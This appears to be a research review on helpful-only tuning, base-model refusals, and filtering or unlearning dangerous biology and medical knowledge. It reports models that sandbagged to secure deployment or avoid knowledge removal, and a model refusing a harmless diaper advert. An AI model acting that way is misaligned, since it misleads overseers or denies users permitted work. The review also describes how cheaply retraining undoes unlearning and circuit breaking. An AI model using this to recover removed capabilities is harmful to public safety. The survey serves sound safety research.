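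The two kinds of training produced different reasoning in Haiku. The version trained only on conversations often quoted its constitution in its reasoning and, when given a harmful request, noted that no safety deliberation was needed. The version also trained on the documents almost never mentioned the constitution and went straight to the task. The researchers think this version had absorbed the character more deeply. Its self-descriptions were less convincing, however, because it often chose "harmless" when asked whether it had been trained to be harmless or helpful-only.

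The models still often validated delusions, despite training meant to stop this, and they behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first. Training on the documents was intended to make better test subjects, but as a side effect, the models that had read them sandbagged much more than the rest. Some did so even without an assigned goal, reasoning that they needed to be deployed or to avoid having knowledge removed, though nobody had told them to care about either.

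Another unintended loss was warmth. The researchers wrote messages in which a user mentions a breakup or a bereavement and then asks an unrelated question. The ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, but many of the helpful-only models, including those with a written character, went straight to the question. A system prompt asking for empathy restored some of the sympathy, so at least part of it was suppressed rather than gone.

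The researchers also looked for distress inside the Qwen models that didn't show in their answers. They trained probes for emotions on short stories, then compared the models' activations on pairs of questions. One question might ask which houseplants are poisonous, and the other would add that the user wants to slip some into a roommate's food. The probes for guilt and desperation responded more to the harmful version, but less than the probe for calm did. The researchers conclude that the training probably isn't hiding strong negative emotions behind calm answers. However, the comparison between guilt and calm relies on the raw strength of different probes, which they acknowledge varies a lot from layer to layer. They put more trust in comparisons between models, which show somewhat less guilt and more calm in the models with a written character.

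### Base models that already refuse

The models described so far had all learned to be harmless before being trained to comply. The researchers also started from open base models, which had not, and trained some of them only on harmless mathematics conversations. These models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests. They had learned from the mathematics conversations to answer as an assistant, and apparently learned to refuse as part of that role.

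If a base model starts refusing after training on only some mathematics, then not all of a tuned model's refusals come from the people who rated its outputs. Many come from pretraining, and tuning makes them more frequent.

Some base models refuse harmful requests without any tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to chat models built on them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not declining everything. On these figures, more than half of the chat models' refusal rate was present before tuning. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the researchers identified refusals by stock phrases at the start of each reply, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's response.

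Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a newer model, the base version of Olmo 3 7B, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They tested it on 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe ones. It refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and only 5.5% of the safe ones, though 27.3% of its replies to the unsafe prompts were still harmful. It refused all eight times it was asked how to commit a massacre, and one of those replies began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

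That sentence is so typical of ChatGPT that the obvious explanation is chatbot transcripts on the recent web, along with the instructions that Olmo's developers added to its base training. Wang and colleagues found paragraphs in Olmo's training text that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", though people also begin paragraphs with the first two.

If transcripts were the whole explanation, older base models would not refuse. They do:

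| Base model | Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | almost none | 13% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | almost none | about half |
| Olmo 3 7B | some, plus instructions added deliberately | 56% |

The first two figures come from Kissane and colleagues and the third from a different set of prompts, so the small difference between LLaMA and Olmo is not meaningful. LLaMA is the important case because Meta collected the web pages in its training data before ChatGPT existed. Pythia is weaker evidence. It often wrote nonsense, and although it refused every harmful request when the prompt began by describing a polite AI assistant, many of those replies only cited a lack of ability or understanding.

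In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted how often chatbot phrases occur in training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, the 383-billion-token collection used to train Pythia. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection that includes chatbot transcripts. In the conversations used for supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, it appears 2,664 times per billion tokens.

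Šekrst tested whether the transcripts in Dolma had taught the base model to deny being conscious, as chatbots usually do. A typical chatbot would complete the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave that word a probability of only 0.1%, contrary to Šekrst's prediction. Supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens raised the probability to 25%.

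The number of examples can't explain the difference. At the rates Šekrst found, the phrase would have appeared roughly 1,100 times in pretraining and 1,700 times in one pass through the fine-tuning conversations. But the fine-tuning examples came close together, at the end of training, and in the assistant's own replies, while the pretraining examples were scattered among trillions of words about other things. The base model had still learned something from them, because it could write a chatbot's lines when a prompt set up a story about one, though it didn't write as the chatbot by default.

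This counts against the idea that a few chatbot transcripts are enough to give a base model a chatbot's habits. But the model was small, and denying consciousness is a much odder habit than refusing to help with a murder, which a model could learn from crime novels written before chatbots existed.

Developers can make a base model safer by adding text to its pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant explains why it won't help. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text reduced the share of harmful completions on one test from 9.89% to 2.92% before any fine-tuning, and that a variant of the method reduced it to 1.01%. The paper also gives examples of a rival model, SafeLM, refusing too much. In one, SafeLM declined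 to design an advertisement for diapers because it would not assist with anything about children's products.

Transcripts, then, are probably why recent base models refuse in ChatGPT's words, and they may make refusals more common. They can't be the only source of refusals, because LLaMA 1 refused without having trained on them. It is hard to say more because developers seldom publish the text they used to train a "base" model, and some may have included safety examples without saying so.

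A base model's tendency to refuse also does not replace harmlessness training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that emergent misalignment was often more common after training base models to comply with harmful requests than after doing the same with models that already had harmlessness training. The earlier training apparently still restrained the model's other behaviour, even after most of its refusals had gone.

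## Models that never learned the dangerous material

A researcher who claims that tuning removed something from a model needs to know how quickly a model that never had it would learn it. *SoK* defines unlearning as perfect when the altered model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Such comparison models are rare because each needs its own pretraining run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), under a computing contract worth $476,000, and published the weights.

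### Taking the biology out

The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted models without the biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virus genetics. The questions are harmless, but their topics are close to dangerous work.

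The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from papers on the test's subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training text. The rest go to the second stage, a small classifier that checks whether they are actually about the unwanted subject. Running both stages takes less than 1% as much computing power as training.

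The strong version of the filter leaves out the classifier and discards every document the word list catches, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak version does the same until the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, when it adds the classifier. In one trial, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it caught were relevant, so the strongly filtered model also wasn't trained on a lot of harmless biology.

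All the models have 6.9 billion parameters. These are the shares of questions they answered correctly:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, 868 questions that are harder to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored without showing the others | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

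The second row is included because models can get many WMDP-Bio questions right without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions without seeing the question. When O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405, the filtered model still beat guessing by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. In the third row, it did no better than guessing. Some of its remaining advantage in the second row probably comes from skill at eliminating wrong answers, though some may come from biology that got past the filter.

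### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 24,453 papers about the test's subjects. They went through the collection twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the training up to that point, while earlier safety tuning and unlearning methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

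The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces the activations it used to. Before any retraining, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores. A model can't learn virus genetics from articles about other things, so circuit breaking must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

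Ten thousand steps is still not much training, since the 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models were originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think finding good training text would be harder, since the WMDP tests and document collections cost over $200,000 to make, and a genuinely dangerous collection might need more expertise.

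Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned, as a chatbot with a search tool would. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

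The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This mostly failed, and on several tests the false documents raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounds like biology made the models better at guessing.

### Pushing against a subject during pretraining

*DETER* first ranked educational web pages by how medical they were and removed the top fifth, measured in tokens. During training, it then followed every 50 ordinary steps with one that adjusted the network to predict the text of the most medical pages worse. The ordinary steps repaired much of the damage this did to everything else.

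To measure resistance, they retrained each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted unseen PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This is how many million tokens that took:

| Model size | Filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
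| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning the dangerous material took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, although the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model. Suppression hardly changed how well the models predicted general text, but it reduced performance on biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, somewhat more than filtering did.

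The suppressed model resists more than ignorance alone would explain, so it is a poor standard for judging removal. The extra resistance does help a developer about to publish a model's weights, but it is small in absolute terms, since the 2.09 million tokens amount to 0.01% of the model's pretraining.

### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in the other

A filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens, and a filtered model in *DETER* gave way after 0.10 million. That is a factor of about 3,000, and the two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

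| | *Deep Ignorance* | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology close to weapons work | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens |
| Removed by the filter | 8.4% of documents | 20% of tokens |
| What counts as recovery | Answering factual questions | Predicting the words of medical papers |

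Size alone can't explain the gap, because the first figure is more than a hundred times the second even as a share of pretraining. The topic also matters, because medicine is common across the web and overlaps with biology that the filter leaves in. The filtered model in *DETER* therefore probably starts with more to build on.

I would not want to put a number on each difference, but the measure looks like the most important one.

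A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a short novel, is enough for a model to learn how medical papers are written but too little for it to learn medicine.

Practice on PubMed papers could restore a filtered model's average prediction penalty without teaching it any medicine. Suppose that one token in twenty in a medical paper depends on medical facts, and that filtering raises the penalty on those tokens by 2. The average penalty then rises by 0.1. If practice lowers the penalty on each of the other nineteen tokens by 0.11, the average returns to roughly where it was, with no improvement on the medical tokens. The unfiltered model that sets the target gets no such practice. *DETER*'s results are consistent with this. Long after the suppressed models had caught up on PubMed text, they still did worse on medical questions than models that had only been filtered.

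Protein models are a useful check because protein sequences have no prose style to learn. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Recovery again meant matching the unfiltered model's predictions. It took far more data than in *DETER*, up to about 1.4 billion tokens for the largest model, but the computing time still cost only $47 to $79. The data are mostly public, so the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues count on hardly exists here.

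The effect of model size is unsettled. The protein models needed more retraining to restore as they grew, while the amount needed for *DETER*'s filtered models stayed flat or fell slightly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that larger language models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining.

Rathi and Radford also showed how much depends on the filter. They removed medicine either by whole documents or by single tokens, replacing each medical token with a blank marker. To compare the two, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

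slowdown = computing power used on the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. Evidently, a lot of medical content appears in documents that are mainly about something else.

### Unlearning after pretraining

Filtering has to happen before a model is trained. Unlearning aims for the same result afterwards, usually by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its performance elsewhere. *DETER*'s table ranks unlearning between filtering and suppression, but this overstates its effectiveness, because the researchers applied it to models they had already filtered. Their method, RMU, pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. When Rathi and Radford applied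 RMU to an unfiltered model, undoing it took 1.5 times fewer tokens than undoing document filtering, and 13 times fewer than undoing token filtering.

RMU also looks better before an attack than after one. At 1 billion parameters, *DETER*'s unlearned model was worse at medical questions than its suppressed model, so a developer who tested the models only before retraining would have preferred unlearning. Most of that advantage disappeared almost immediately once retraining began.

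*Erase or Hide?* offers an explanation, based on estimates of how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a supposedly forgotten answer. After unlearning, the neurons that supported the answer had mostly kept their influence, while others had begun to suppress it, much like the "wrapper" in the letter-counting models. When the Llama model was retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the rest reached 68% with one unlearning method, 53% with RMU and 18% with another. The paper treats 33% as the level of guessing, so the first two results are good evidence of hidden knowledge, but the third is not.

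Unlearning may not have to work this way. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that most methods aren't selective enough. When they made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, the change disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Much of the apparent forgetting was damage to general mechanisms for answering such questions, which retraining on other facts repairs. Across 50 runs, retraining could reverse only the unlearning that happened after general performance had worsened by 0.1%.

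Their own method removes the patterns that many texts share, in both the activations and the training signal, before calculating each change to the weights, so that what remains is more specific to the fact in question. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced accuracy after a retraining attack by over 30 times as much as circuit breaking did. This is the best evidence here that something close to removal is possible after pretraining, but the experiment covered only a few hundred short facts and did not include a comparison model that had never learned them.

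### Facts, skills and tendencies

Hacking is harder to filter out than facts about viruses, because it draws on ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cut and 33% for its predecessor. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the gain over the predecessor remained.

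The result is weak evidence about filtering from the start. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, mentions cuts to both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the base had already been trained on whatever hacking material Kimi K3's training text contained. Moonshot's stated aim was also narrower than removing hacking knowledge. It wanted to avoid publishing weights more capable of cyberattacks than any existing model.

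A model needs even less specialised material to produce rude or violent language. A model trained on descriptions of a worthless coin and letters that address their reader as "you" can combine the two to call someone worthless. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as abuse or a willingness to help with crimes.

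They tested this on two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting retraining on harmful replies, and it was considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of compliance. Other researchers had already found that models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text can be worse at recognising it. The two models tested are small, and the rule surely has exceptions, since *Alignment Pretraining* reduced its models' bad choices by filtering the text about AI in their training data.

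If the distinction holds, there may be no clean baseline for measuring abuse, partisanship or prejudice. A developer can leave a particular virus out of a model's training data, but leaving out everything contemptuous would remove most novels and a good deal of history. The resulting model would differ from an ordinary one in far more than its tone.

### Limiting abilities and aligning behaviour

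Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat limiting a model's abilities as a separate goal from alignment. They say alignment depends on context, because a reply that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. In their view, some abilities, such as giving detailed instructions for making a pathogen deadlier, should be unavailable in any context. They propose enforcing these limits in the training data, in the weights, and in filters around the finished system.

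They consider the objection that a fully aligned model would need no such limits, since it would keep its own dangerous abilities in check. They answer that alignment can fail, so there should be a second safeguard. This seems right for published weights, because anyone can retrain a well-behaved model to misbehave. They also consider the opposite objection, that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without general damage. They reply that making the knowledge more expensive to recover still stops most attackers, who have limited resources. Whether it does depends on how expensive recovery is, and $80 would not stop many people.

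The evidence gives less support to their conjecture that limits on abilities, rather than alignment itself, cause most of the alignment tax. InstructGPT showed this tax after very little training on harmful requests.

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to pursue both goals, and the filtered models show why both are needed. A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it, so developers still have to train it to decline. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a user by listing dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer, and another described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

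Teaching a model to refuse questions about material it never learned turned out to be easier than expected, at least with token filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. That model was much worse at telling one medical field from another, so a developer who wanted it to discuss neurology but not infectious disease would have a harder time.
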